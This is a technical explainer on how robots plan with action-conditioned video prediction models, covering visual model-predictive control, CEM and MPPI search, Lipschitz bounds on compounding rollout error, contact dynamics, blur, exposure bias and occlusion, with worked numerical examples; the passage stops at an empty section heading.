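# Compounding prediction error in video prediction and the limits of model-based robot planning

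## How does a robot plan with a video prediction model?

A robot can choose how to move by predicting what its camera would show after each of many possible movements and making the movement whose predicted result looks best. Researchers have built robots that work this way since 2016, mostly arms that push, grasp or fold things on a table. The predictions run several frames ahead, and the model computes each frame from frames it has just predicted, so a mistake in an early frame passes into later ones and can grow. This is called compounding error, and it should limit how far ahead such a robot can usefully plan. Experiments are needed to measure how tight that limit is and to test whether it comes from prediction or from the way the robot scores and searches its options.

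Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup across a table, with one fixed camera over its shoulder. Conventional software separates the scene into objects, fits a 3D shape to the cup, runs a physics simulation with an estimated mass and friction, and then picks a push. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) give the example of a cup of coffee: if the estimate of how much coffee it holds is slightly wrong, the robot may push too high and spill it. They replaced all these steps with one neural network that predicts images. They trained it on unlabelled recordings of about 50,000 pushing attempts that ten arms had made at random in bins of assorted objects.

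### The prediction model and its rollout

An action-conditioned video prediction model takes one or more recent camera frames and a sequence of actions, and outputs the frames that should follow. An action is a small thing here, such as a target pose for the gripper or a shift of a few centimetres. The conditioning on actions is what makes the model useful for planning: the same starting frame with a different push should give a different video. Hou, Li and colleagues, in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, write such a model as a probability distribution. Leaving out an optional language instruction, it is

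$$p(v_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_t,\; a_{t:t+H-1})$$

where $o_t$ is what the camera shows now, $a_{t:t+H-1}$ are the next $H$ actions and $v_{t+1:t+H}$ are the $H$ frames that result. The number $H$ is the planning horizon. Hou and colleagues use "world model" for the wider class of models that predict how a robot's surroundings change under its actions, whether or not the output is a picture. A latent world model, for instance, predicts a compact set of numerical features of the scene and need not draw anything.

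Most video prediction models produce the future one frame at a time. Write $I$ for a real frame, $\hat I$ for a predicted one, and $f$ for a model that needs two frames of context (two, because a single still image does not reveal how fast the cup is moving). Then

$$\hat I_{t+1} = f(I_{t-1}, I_t, a_t)$$
$$\hat I_{t+2} = f(I_t, \hat I_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$
$$\hat I_{t+3} = f(\hat I_{t+1}, \hat I_{t+2}, a_{t+2})$$

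By the third line, both input frames are the model's own predictions, though many models also carry an internal memory from step to step that keeps some trace of the real frames. A chain of predictions like this is called a rollout. In *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016) treated the position of the gripper the same way. The network receives the true pose at the start and then predicts later poses from the actions. The model in *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) starts from 2 real frames and predicts 13 more.

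Some models predict several frames in a single pass. In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) included one that outputs five. To get ten, they fed its output back in and ran it again. Such a model still predicts from its own output, but less often than a model that predicts one frame at a time.

### Predicting motion rather than pictures

The first systems did not draw the next frame from scratch. Most of a tabletop scene stays put between one frame and the next, and the cup keeps its colours when it moves. So Finn and colleagues had the network predict only the motion, and then built the new frame by copying pixels from the old one:

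$$\hat I_{t+1}(x,y) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} m_{xy}(k,l)\, \hat I_t(x-k,\, y-l)$$

For every pixel $(x,y)$ of the new frame, the weights $m_{xy}$ form a probability distribution over the small neighbourhood of the old frame that the pixel might have come from. The pixel's value is the weighted average of the old pixel values in that neighbourhood. On the first step, the real image replaces $\hat I_t$.

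That is the most flexible version, with separate weights for each pixel. In a second version, the network predicts ten motions for the whole image and a set of masks that determine where each motion applies, because the pixels of a rigid object move together. A third uses geometric transformations (shifts, rotations, stretches) instead of the ten sets of weights. All three include a background mask, which lets the network copy the table directly. The network is trained only to match the next real image and receives no information about where anything moved. It learns to estimate motion, producing what engineers call a flow map, because this helps it predict the image correctly.

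Finn and Levine then put the flow map to a second use. Suppose a user clicks on a pixel of the cup. Make a map the size of the image, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and move it with the same flow that moves the colours:

$$\hat P_{t+1} = \hat F_t \diamond \hat P_t$$

Here $\hat F_t$ is the flow the model predicts for the action at time $t$, and the diamond stands for the copying operation above. Repeating this $H$ times gives a probability map of where the clicked point will be at the end of the plan.

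For example, suppose the image is one-dimensional and the flow puts weight 0.8 on each pixel's left neighbour and 0.2 on the pixel itself, so that the cup probably moves one pixel to the right but may not move at all. After one step, the map holds 0.8 at one pixel to the right and 0.2 at the start. After two steps, it holds 0.64 at two pixels to the right, 0.32 at one pixel and 0.04 at the start. The planner can read the cup's likely position from this map, so it doesn't need to recognise a cup in a predicted image. Predicting images still matters because it supplies the training signal.

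When the arm passes in front of the cup, a model that copies only from the previous frame has no cup pixels left to copy, and the probability map moves away with the arm. Ebert and colleagues kept the first frame, a real photograph, available for copying throughout the rollout, so that the cup can reappear once the arm has passed.

Newer models mostly generate images differently, though the planning loop around them has changed much less. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion and flow matching now dominate. Both turn random noise into a video over many small steps, and the "flow" in flow matching does not refer to pixel motion. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026), for example, adapts a general-purpose video generator to predict what the camera would record, given a single frame and a prescribed sequence of movements for two arms.

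### Specifying the goal

To compare predicted futures, the robot first needs to give each one a score. Ebert and colleagues describe three ways for a user to specify the goal that the scores are based on.

The user can click on the cup and then on the place where it should go. Finn and Levine scored a candidate plan by the probability that the final map $\hat P$ assigns to the destination. That has a drawback if the destination is on the far side of the table, since no short plan gets there and every candidate then scores about zero. Ebert and colleagues used the expected distance to the destination $g$ instead, added up over the plan:

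$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \hat P_{t+k}} \lVert d - g \rVert$$

In the two-pixel example, with the destination two pixels to the right, the expected distance after the second step is 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.4 pixels. This cost falls whenever the cup moves toward the destination, even if the cup cannot get there within $H$ steps.

Another option is a goal image, a photograph of the table as it should look afterwards. Tian and colleagues scored plans for their simulated pushing tasks by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted frame and the photograph. Ebert and colleagues warn against this because the arm and its shadow cover more of the image than the cup does, so a plan can score well by putting the arm where it stood in the photograph without moving the cup. They trained a second network to find the user's marked point on the cup in the start, goal and current images,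 and went back to measuring distances for that point. Latent world models avoid raw pixels altogether. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared difference between the predicted features at the end of the plan and the features of the goal image.

Some goals have no single correct picture. If the cup should stand in front of the plate, wherever the plate happens to be, a few example images of success describe the goal better than one image can. For such goals, Ebert and colleagues trained a success classifier, a network that takes an image and outputs the probability that the task is done. They first trained it on many other tasks so that about five example images would be enough for a new one. Because such a classifier makes mistakes on unfamiliar images, they gave a predicted frame no credit unless its probability of success passed a threshold.

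### Searching for a plan

A candidate plan is a list of $H$ actions. Each action has five numbers, so there are far too many possible lists to try them all, and the robot samples instead. The standard procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In Finn and Levine's system, the planner drew 40 random action sequences, ran the prediction model on each, and scored the results. It then fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the 10 best and drew 40 new sequences from it. After four rounds, or 160 rollouts, it took the best sequence found, and only then did the arm start to move. Once the arm was moving there was less time, so the planner used a single round of 20 sequences.

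Ebert and colleagues added two refinements. The planner rejects any sampled action outside a permitted range, because the model learned from ordinary movements and its predictions for unusual ones are unreliable. Each new search also starts near the previous plan, minus the action already taken. Otherwise, the robot might keep switching between a push and a grasp without making progress.

CEM treats the sequences it keeps as equally good and throws the rest away. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, developed for simulated vehicles, is softer. It averages all the sampled sequences and gives the cheaper ones more weight. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) has the weight of sequence $n$, with cost $C_n$,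 as

$$w_n = \frac{\exp\left(-(C_n - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-(C_m - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}$$

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how much differences in cost affect the weights. At $\lambda = 1$, three sequences with costs 1, 2 and 4 get weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first gets almost all the weight, and at $\lambda = 10$ the weights are nearly even, at 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. If CEM kept the best two, it would weight the three sequences 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) preferred the softer rule in their work with robot hands, *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, because it draws on more of the samples.

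Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) note in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* that these two methods are still the usual choice for planning with visual world models, though they propose a tree search. Other recent systems hardly search. The humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) assembles a small set of candidate movements from known building blocks and past successes, predicts the camera frames for each, and scores the progress they show, such as how high an object rises. If no candidate passes its checks, a large general-purpose AI model uses the current images to choose an action instead.

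### Acting, observing and planning again

After finding a good sequence of actions, Finn and Levine's robot executed only the first one. It then took a new picture, used optical flow (a standard technique for matching points between successive images) to find where the clicked point on the cup had moved, and started a new search from there. Engineers call this pattern model-predictive control (MPC). When it uses a video prediction model, the method is called visual MPC or visual foresight.

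The horizon is easily confused with the length of the task and the number of times the robot plans. Finn and Levine used a horizon of 3 steps, about 800 milliseconds, in tasks of 15 steps, and replanned at every step. The robot therefore planned up to 15 times, and no single plan covered more than a fifth of the task. Each plan held one command constant over its three steps, which left only five numbers to search over. The robot in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) planned 5 steps, carried out all of them, and repeated this until it had taken 30 steps, so it planned six times. In general, a task of $T$ steps with $n$ actions executed per plan needs about $T/n$ plans, whatever the horizon.

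A short horizon can therefore work for a much longer task, as long as each short plan can improve the score, as when the gripper pushes the cup straight towards its destination. But if the gripper starts on the wrong side of the cup, it has to travel around it first. Gao and colleagues describe this situation with a block, where the score does not improve during the detour and may well get worse. If the horizon ends before the pushing begins, no candidate plan's score includes the benefit of the detour, so the planner has no basis for choosing it. The main advantage of a long horizon is that a single plan can include both the detour and the push.

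In closed-loop control, the robot makes a new observation and plans again after each action. In open-loop control, it carries out the whole plan without making new observations. The five-step blocks fall in between. A robot that takes a new picture at every step can still be partly open loop. In one variant that Ebert and colleagues tried, the planner received the new image but took the cup's current position from the model's earlier prediction instead of locating the cup in the image. An error in the cup's position could therefore persist however many new pictures the robot took.

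Nagabandi and colleagues give preventing model error from accumulating as a reason to replan at every step. Replanning does stop errors in one plan from carrying over into the next, but errors can still accumulate within each plan. Each search compares candidate plans by their predicted futures, and even when a ten-step rollout starts from a new observation, its last frame comes after nine predicted ones.

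## How fast does a small one-step error grow?

Suppose a video prediction model misplaces a cup by half a pixel every time it predicts a frame. If these errors simply add up, the cup is 5 pixels off after ten frames. The total could also be much larger or smaller, because each step changes the errors from earlier steps. Over a long rollout, the total depends more on whether the motion enlarges or shrinks those earlier errors than on the half pixel added at each step.

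### The bound

Let $x_h$ be the true state of the scene after $h$ steps, $\hat x_h$ the predicted state and $d_h$ the distance between them. A state has to include everything the next prediction depends on, so for a model with two frames of context it is a pair of frames. The rollout starts from real frames, which makes $d_0 = 0$. On each step the model adds a fresh error of at most $e$, and the existing error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most $L$:

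$$d_{h+1} \le L\,d_h + e$$

So $d_1 \le e$, $d_2 \le e + Le$, $d_3 \le e + Le + L^2e$, and after $H$ steps

$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $d_H \le He$ when $L = 1$. Many recent papers on world models contain a version of this result. *ATLAS* (2026), for instance, proves it in a few lines for predicted features instead of images.

The factor $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. When the same action is applied to two slightly different scenes, the distance between the outcomes can be divided by the distance between the starting scenes. $L$ is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of scenes and all actions. Pushing a cup into the corner of a tray gives a ratio below 1, because the cup ends up in the corner from a range of starting points. Carrying the cup in a firm grip gives a ratio of 1, because a one-pixel error stays a one-pixel error. Pushing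 the cup with a fingertip slightly off centre gives a ratio above 1, because the cup moves sideways and leaves the fingertip further off centre.

With $e$ = 0.5 pixels and $L$ = 0.8, the bound is 2.2 pixels after 10 steps and never passes 2.5, because earlier errors shrink with each step. At $L$ = 1, it is 5 pixels after 10 steps and 10 after 20. At $L$ = 1.2, it is about 13 pixels after 10 steps and 93 after 20, slightly more than the diagonal of a 64-by-64-pixel image. The predicted position of a cup that stays in view can't be off by that much, so the bound is no longer useful by then. After 3 steps, the horizon Finn and Levine used, the three bounds are still close together, at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 pixels.

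The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. At $L$ = 1.2, half a pixel of error in the first of 20 predictions can grow to 16 pixels by the end, while the same error in the last prediction stays half a pixel. At $L$ = 0.8, the early error shrinks to less than a hundredth of a pixel. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, point out that one-step training gives every transition the same weight regardless of timing.

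A more accurate model also helps less when $L$ is above 1. Halving $e$ doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches a given size when $L = 1$, but adds fewer than four steps when $L = 1.2$.

### The model's L or the world's?

Both the model and the world can stretch an error. Write $\hat F$ for the model's next state and $F$ for the real one. One way to compare them is to ask what the model would have predicted from the true state:

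$$\lVert \hat F(\hat x) - F(x)\rVert \le \lVert \hat F(\hat x) - \hat F(x)\rVert + \lVert \hat F(x) - F(x)\rVert$$

Here the model does the stretching, so $L$ is the model's constant, and $e$ is the model's error when it starts from a true state. It is equally valid to ask what the world would have done from the predicted state:

$$\lVert \hat F(\hat x) - F(x)\rVert \le \lVert \hat F(\hat x) - F(\hat x)\rVert + \lVert F(\hat x) - F(x)\rVert$$

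Now $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, and $e$ is the model's error when it starts from a predicted state. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove the bound with the true dynamics' constant and with the model's, so the smaller one applies, provided the one-step error stays below $e$ in every state.

That condition is hard to check for images. A predicted frame in which the cup is smeared over several pixels is not a picture of any real table, so nobody can say which frame should follow it or measure the model's error there. Researchers instead measure one-step error on recorded footage, where each prediction starts from a true state. The version with the model's $L$ uses this measurement, so it is the usable one for video prediction.

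The model's $L$ depends on training as well as on the scene. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured the factor by which a model spreads pairs of states apart over 20 steps, and reported the 95th percentile across pairs. On Moving-MNIST, a standard set of videos of drifting handwritten digits, this factor was about 5 for a model trained to predict only one step ahead. It fell to about 1 when training also penalised disagreement with real footage up to 20 steps ahead. The same change lowered the factor from 2.5 to 1.7 for a simulated pendulum and left it at about 3 for a cart balancing a pole.

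A ratio of 5 over 20 steps is about 1.08 per step, well below the 1.2 in the worked example. But 1.08 is a lower limit on $L$, because $L$ covers every possible pair of states and Bhand and Joshi could sample only a few hundred.

Lowering $L$ doesn't always help. Asadi and colleagues capped the weights of neural networks, which caps $L$, and then trained controllers for a pendulum and a cart-and-pole inside the resulting models. An intermediate cap gave the best controllers. Presumably a model with a very low $L$ cannot reproduce dynamics that spread states apart, so its one-step error rises.

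### Constant bias and random error

The bound allows for the case where every error points the same way. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) notes that it assumes no cancellation and so can be conservative. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, as likely to fall left as right, with a typical (root-mean-square) size of $e$. Their variances add, so at $L$ = 1 the typical total is $e\sqrt{H}$, compared with $eH$ for a model that puts the cup half a pixel too far left every time. If each step multiplies existing errors by exactly $L$, the typical random total for other values of $L$ is

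$$e\,\sqrt{\frac{L^{2H} - 1}{L^2 - 1}}$$

For a one-step error of 0.5 pixels, this gives the following totals in pixels:

| L | Bias, 10 steps | Random, 10 steps | Bias, 20 steps | Random, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 93.3 | 28.9 |

The values in the bias columns equal the bound. Asadi and colleagues show why with a simple case in which the world multiplies the state by a constant at each step, and the model does the same but adds a fixed amount. The error then equals the bound, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

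Cancellation makes a large difference at $L$ = 1. At $L$ = 1.2, random errors start lower but still grow exponentially, because every later step amplifies any early error that didn't cancel. A learned model's errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that underestimates how slippery the table is will do so in every frame.

### When the outcome is uncertain

A push may have several outcomes, and a model may predict a probability for each. Asadi and colleagues extended the bound to this case by measuring the distance between probability distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the cup slips 10 pixels left or right with equal chance and the model predicts 11 pixels left or right with equal chance, the Wasserstein distance is 1 pixel. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,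 a more common measure, is infinite here because the model assigns no probability to either real outcome.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest Wasserstein distance between a one-step prediction and the truth. If the prediction and the real world start from the same distribution and follow the same actions, the distance after $H$ steps satisfies

$$W_H \le \Delta \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \bar K^i, \qquad \bar K = \min(K_F, K_T)$$

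where $K_F$ is the model's Lipschitz constant and $K_T$ the world's. It is the same sum as before, with $\Delta$ in place of $e$.

The assumptions are demanding. $\Delta$ must hold for every state and action, including those missing from the training data. The model must also make each prediction by drawing a deterministic rule at random, with probabilities that may depend on the action but not on the state. $K_F$ is then the constant of the most expansive rule, however rarely that rule is drawn. In Asadi and colleagues' example of moving around a grid with obstacles, $K_F$ is 2 because a wall can block a move from one cell but not from its neighbour, which leaves two adjacent positions two cells apart.

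The theorem also assumes that the action sequence is fixed in advance. CEM meets this condition because it draws a whole sequence before the rollout begins, but a controller that picks each action based on the latest predicted state does not.

### Errors that level off

When $L$ is above 1, the bound allows prediction errors to grow exponentially, but it is only an upper limit, so actual errors may grow more slowly. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, examined how errors grow in practice.

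They began with an artificial linear system of three variables whose stability they could adjust with one number, $\rho$, its pole or eigenvalue. In the long run, a disturbance dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For each of ten values of $\rho$ between 0.01 and 1.1, they recorded 100 trajectories with random actions and trained small neural networks to predict one step ahead. They then compared the networks' rollouts with 100 new trajectories.

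In the stable systems, the error fell over the first few steps, then stayed flat. Below $\rho$ = 0.25, the value of $\rho$ made little difference. Accuracy dropped quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the error grew so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not plot it.

The initial fall occurs because the network predicted the influence of the starting state badly, and in a stable system that influence fades. The predictions were bad because each trajectory had its own randomly drawn links between the variables, which the network had no information about. The influence took about 5 steps to become negligible at $\rho$ = 0.01, 22 steps at $\rho$ = 0.5 and 168 at $\rho$ = 0.9.

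A stable system can still have an $L$ above 1. Take two variables with $\rho$ = 0.5 and a link between them:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error of 1 in the second variable has length 1.12 after one step, 1.03 after two and 0.76 after three, and keeps shrinking. The matrix still has $L$ = 1.21, because a single step can stretch an error by that factor. If the model has the same matrix and $e$ is 0.5, the bound after 20 steps is about 100, while the real error cannot exceed 2.7 however long the rollout runs. The bound applies the largest stretch at every step, but in this system an error does not stay in the direction that stretches most.

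Lambert and colleagues saw the effect of these links when they enlarged the system from 3 variables to 81 and kept $\rho$ at 0.5. Error grew rapidly with the number of variables because each variable depended on a larger sum of others. When they limited the size of that sum, the larger systems started with somewhat higher error, but it did not compound any faster.

Noise raised the size of the error ($e$ in the bound) but not its growth rate ($L$). Removing the random disturbances changed little, because the effects of the actions, which also varied at random between trajectories, were a larger source of error. Setting those effects to zero cut the error about a hundredfold. Raising the disturbances from 10 to 15 times their normal size made predictions about 15 times worse, but the error did not grow at a faster rate from step to step.

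The next experiments used three simulated robots: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that keeps itself level, and an arm, Reacher, that moves its tip to a target. The cart and the quadrotor, which both balance around an unstable point, had similar error curves, while the arm's curve differed. The choice of network affected the error less than the choice of robot did, and the most accurate type of network varied between robots. When controllers chose each action from the predicted state instead of replaying the recorded actions, errors were roughly ten times larger on all three robots.

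Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot. Predictions for the quadrotor were better when the data had fewer samples per second. At lower sampling rates, each step contained more real motion relative to sensor noise, and the same number of steps covered more time.

In many of the simulated tasks, the error rose at first and then levelled off or grew slowly. But Lambert and colleagues remark that in most cases the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error flattened. By their measure of long-range error, a "model" that always predicted zero was highly competitive.

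An error can level off because old errors die away, as in the stable linear systems, in which case it may settle at a low value. It can also level off because it has no room left to grow. Lambert and colleagues tested the chaotic Lorenz equations, in which tiny differences grow exponentially but the state never leaves a limited region. The prediction error there oscillated, with a size proportional to the distance between the two points that the state circles. The error in a cup's predicted position is similarly limited by the size of the camera image. Two points picked at random in a 64-by-64-pixel image are on average about 33 pixels apart, so if the error curve flattens near 33 pixels, the model is probably predicting the cup's position no better than chance.

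In some rollouts, the error never levels off. Li and colleagues tested MoSim, a learned simulator of jointed bodies, on a simulated running cheetah. With random actions, its mean squared error was 0.05 after one step, 0.23 after 16 and 0.32 after both 100 and 200. They also tested a model trained on recordings of a skilled running controller, using similar recordings. Its error was 0.28 after one step, 1.8 after 16 and 11 after 100, and the rollout broke down numerically before step 200. This may be because running involves faster motion and harder impacts with the ground than random twitching.

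### Why contact is different

For a robot that pushes and grasps, prediction errors grow fastest at contact. Suppose two predicted gripper positions differ by 2 mm, and the fingers close on a cup's rim from one position but just miss it from the other. If the gripper then rises by 100 mm, the cup rises with it in the first case and stays on the table in the second. A 2 mm difference in gripper position has become a 100 mm difference in cup position, which is 50 times larger.

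Toppling is similar. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) shows a block landing on one corner from two almost identical starts. The block's centre of mass is just left of the corner in one case and just right of it in the other, and a moment later its positions in the two cases are very different.

*A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) measured how much the outcome varies when a robot repeats the same push. An industrial robot used a vertical rod to push a steel block one centimetre at a time, at 11 points along one side and at many angles. It repeated each push 100 times, from starting positions that were identical to within the precision of its sensors and motors. Depending on the push, the block's paths converged, spread out or split into separate groups. The standard deviation of the outcome was between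 10% and 40% of the expected motion, or 1 to 4 mm for a block that moves 10 mm.

These percentages are not values of $L$, because the differences between starts were too small to measure and friction may have varied from one push to the next. The data do show that the spread depends strongly on where and at what angle the rod pushes, and much less on the surface under the block. A robot could therefore limit its errors somewhat by choosing pushes that make the paths converge.

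Li and colleagues say that $L$ is usually above 1 in contact-rich manipulation. That is plausible for the worst case, but contact changes are brief. In recordings of five manipulation tasks, *TacPAC* (2026) found that contact transitions took up 4.9% of the frames and produced 18.6% of the change in the touch-sensor images. Contact can also shrink errors. When a toppled block comes to rest flat on one face, for example, small errors in its tilt disappear. The average growth factor over a whole rollout may therefore be much closer to 1 than the growth factor at the moment of contact.

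A single value of $L$ can't represent this, but the step-by-step inequality still works if $L$ changes along the way. If $e$ is 0.5 pixels and $L$ is 1 at every step, the bound after 10 steps is 5 pixels. If $L$ is instead 10 at one contact step, the bound is 9.5 pixels when the contact is at step 2 and 45.5 pixels when it is at step 10. A later contact raises the bound more because it multiplies more accumulated error. A fresh camera image just before the contact would remove most of that error.

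Touch sensors can detect contacts that a camera misses. In *FeelWorld*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts touch along with images, and tested it on grasping chips, grasping fruit and plugging in a USB connector. Over 10 steps, it lowered LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, from 0.084 to 0.058, or by about 31%. After 80 steps, its LPIPS was 61% lower than a camera-only model's. We would expect the gap to widen like this if mistakes about contact compound, but Ma and colleagues also trained their model on its own rollouts, which may account for part of the widening.

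Contact is also hard to learn. Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions, but the velocity of a hard object changes almost instantly when it hits something. Parmar and colleagues trained networks on a simulated 10 cm cube that tumbles to rest, and varied the stiffness of the contact. At the highest stiffness, long-range prediction needed about 100 times as much data. Even at that stiffness, the cube sank 12 mm into the floor, so real objects, which barely deform, should be harder still.

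A network that smooths over a contact will have a smaller $L$ there than the world does, but it adds a large fresh error. When a grasp might just miss, the network may predict something between a lifted cup and a cup left on the table, which can appear in a video as a blurred or doubled cup.

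## Why do predicted images blur and drift?

The doubled cup appears because early video prediction models learned by minimising squared pixel error. When the future is uncertain, the image with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possible futures. Predicted images also go wrong because each step spreads an object's predicted position a little further, later predictions start from generated frames unlike any in the training data, and the robot's arm hides objects.

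### Averaging the possible futures

Suppose a bright cup (brightness 1) on a dark table (brightness 0) slips one place to the left half the time and one place to the right the other half, and nothing in the input frames indicates which. If the model predicts brightness $v$ at the left-hand place, its expected squared error there is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

The expected squared error on the left is lowest at $v$ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The same holds on the right, so the best prediction is two half-bright cups, with a total expected error of 0.5. A model that always draws one sharp cup on the left has no error half the time and an error of 2 the other half, because one cup is missing and another shouldn't be there. Its average error is 1, so training favours the two half-bright cups, even though that image never occurs.

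Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, described this blur and found that it gets worse further into the future. They trained one network on squared error, fed its first predicted frame back in to get a second, and scored only the moving parts of the image. The network's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared error; higher is better) fell from 27.6 decibels on the first frame to 22.5 on the second, so the squared error roughly tripled. Repeating the last real frame scored higher on both frames, at 28.6 and 26.3.

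Switching to absolute error makes the model predict the median instead of the average, which can be worse. If the cup is equally likely to go in any of eight directions, each destination is empty seven times out of eight. The median brightness at each destination is then that of the table, so the cup disappears from the predicted image.

Giving a model the robot's actions removes some of the uncertainty. When Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues withheld the actions from the 2016 motion-copying model in *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017), it blurred out the whole arm. With the actions, the arm's path was mostly settled, but the motion of the pushed objects, which is the important part for a planner, was still uncertain.

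A planner that follows a clicked point can use an averaged future, since a map with 0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right correctly describes a point that is equally likely to end up on either side. But the model treats every pixel as independent. Suppose the user marks both ends of the cup and wants the whole cup on the left. Finn and Levine added the log-probabilities of the marked points, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities, so this plan would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true probability is 0.5, because the two ends of a rigid cup move together.

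### Spreading at every step

Finn and Levine point out that the predicted flow acts like one step of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next position depends only on the current one. Applying the flow repeatedly therefore spreads the position map as fast as independent errors accumulate when $L$ = 1. If each step adds a standard deviation of 1 pixel along each axis of the image, the total standard deviation after $n$ steps is $\sqrt{n}$ pixels, or 1.7 pixels after 3 steps and 3.9 after 15.

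This spreading affects how plans are scored. Suppose a plan is perfect, so the map is centred exactly on the destination. If the map is roughly bell-shaped, the probability at the destination after $n$ steps is about $1/(2\pi n)$, or 5% after 3 steps and 1% after 15. Later systems scored plans by the expected distance to the destination, which is about $1.25\sqrt{n}$ pixels, or 4.9 pixels after 15 steps. In Finn and Levine's pushing tasks, the marked points started only 5.1 pixels from their goals on average, so with this much spreading, a perfect 15-step plan would score hardly better than not moving the object at all.

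Some spreading occurs even when the motion is known exactly. If a cup moves exactly half a pixel per step, a flow that copies whole pixels can only represent this by putting half the weight on staying and half on moving one pixel. This spreads the cup's predicted position with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels after one step, which grows to 1.9 pixels after 15 steps. The same flow moves the colours, so the cup in the predicted image blurs as well.

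The map can also be too narrow, because the chain draws a fresh error at each step and so cannot represent a constant bias. If the cup gains 1 pixel at every step, or loses 1 at every step, it is 15 pixels ahead or behind after 15 steps, about four times the map's 3.9 pixels.

### Predicting from generated frames

Many models are trained to predict the next frame from real past frames, but in a rollout they receive their own predictions as input. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In the cup example, every training video contains one sharp cup, but the first predicted frame contains two half-bright ones. The model must then predict how a push moves two half-bright cups, and nothing in the training data constrains that prediction. The model might move one cup, merge the two or erase both.

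Exposure bias makes the model's $L$ in the bound large. The generated frame may differ only slightly from the real one, but if the network responds erratically to the difference, its next predictions from the two frames can be far apart. A low one-step error on recorded footage doesn't rule this out, because every test input is real.

In *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model*, Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues (2019) consider compounding errors much more challenging when the inputs are images rather than compact descriptions of the state. One likely reason is that a slightly wrong image usually matches no real scene, while a list of joint angles with small errors still describes a possible pose.

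Sodhani and colleagues write that models with built-in randomness also tend to become inconsistent over many steps, since most of them learn from one-step predictions. Training a model on its own rollouts is one way to reduce the mismatch between one-step training and many-step prediction.

### Hidden objects

A model can correctly predict a cup reappearing from behind the arm only if it has kept the cup's image from an earlier frame. In *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters on a real Sawyer arm. They compared the older model, which lacks this memory, with the one that keeps the first real frame.

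In a pushing task where nothing was hidden, the older model and the one with access to the first frame did about equally well. In a second task, the robot had to push one object around another without moving the second, which the gripper often hid from the camera. With the older model, the pushed object ended up 3.5 pixels closer to its goal for familiar objects and 0.8 pixels closer for new ones, in 64-by-64-pixel images. With the first frame available, it ended up 8.2 and 10.6 pixels closer. The object that should have stayed still moved about 1 pixel in every case. The comparison used only eight arrangements, but the gap is large, and the similar results without occlusion suggest that memory of hidden objects caused it.

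This kind of memory relies on hidden objects staying where they are. If the arm nudges a cup while blocking the camera's view of it, copying from the first frame would put a sharp image of the cup in its old place. Ebert and colleagues also report that repeated occlusions made the system lose track of the object.

Observing again doesn't always help, because the new observation can introduce an error of its own. In one of Finn and Levine's trials, the robot was supposed to leave a can alone. When the arm moved in front of the can, the tracker shifted the marked point from the can to the arm, and the arm later bumped into the can.

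A model cannot copy an object from earlier frames if the object was already hidden in the first one. *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior* (Denton and Fergus, 2018) shows robot videos in which the arm covers much of the background at the start. When the arm moves away in the predicted video, the model fills the gap with crisp, plausible objects that it has invented, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the real ones.

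### Two kinds of uncertainty

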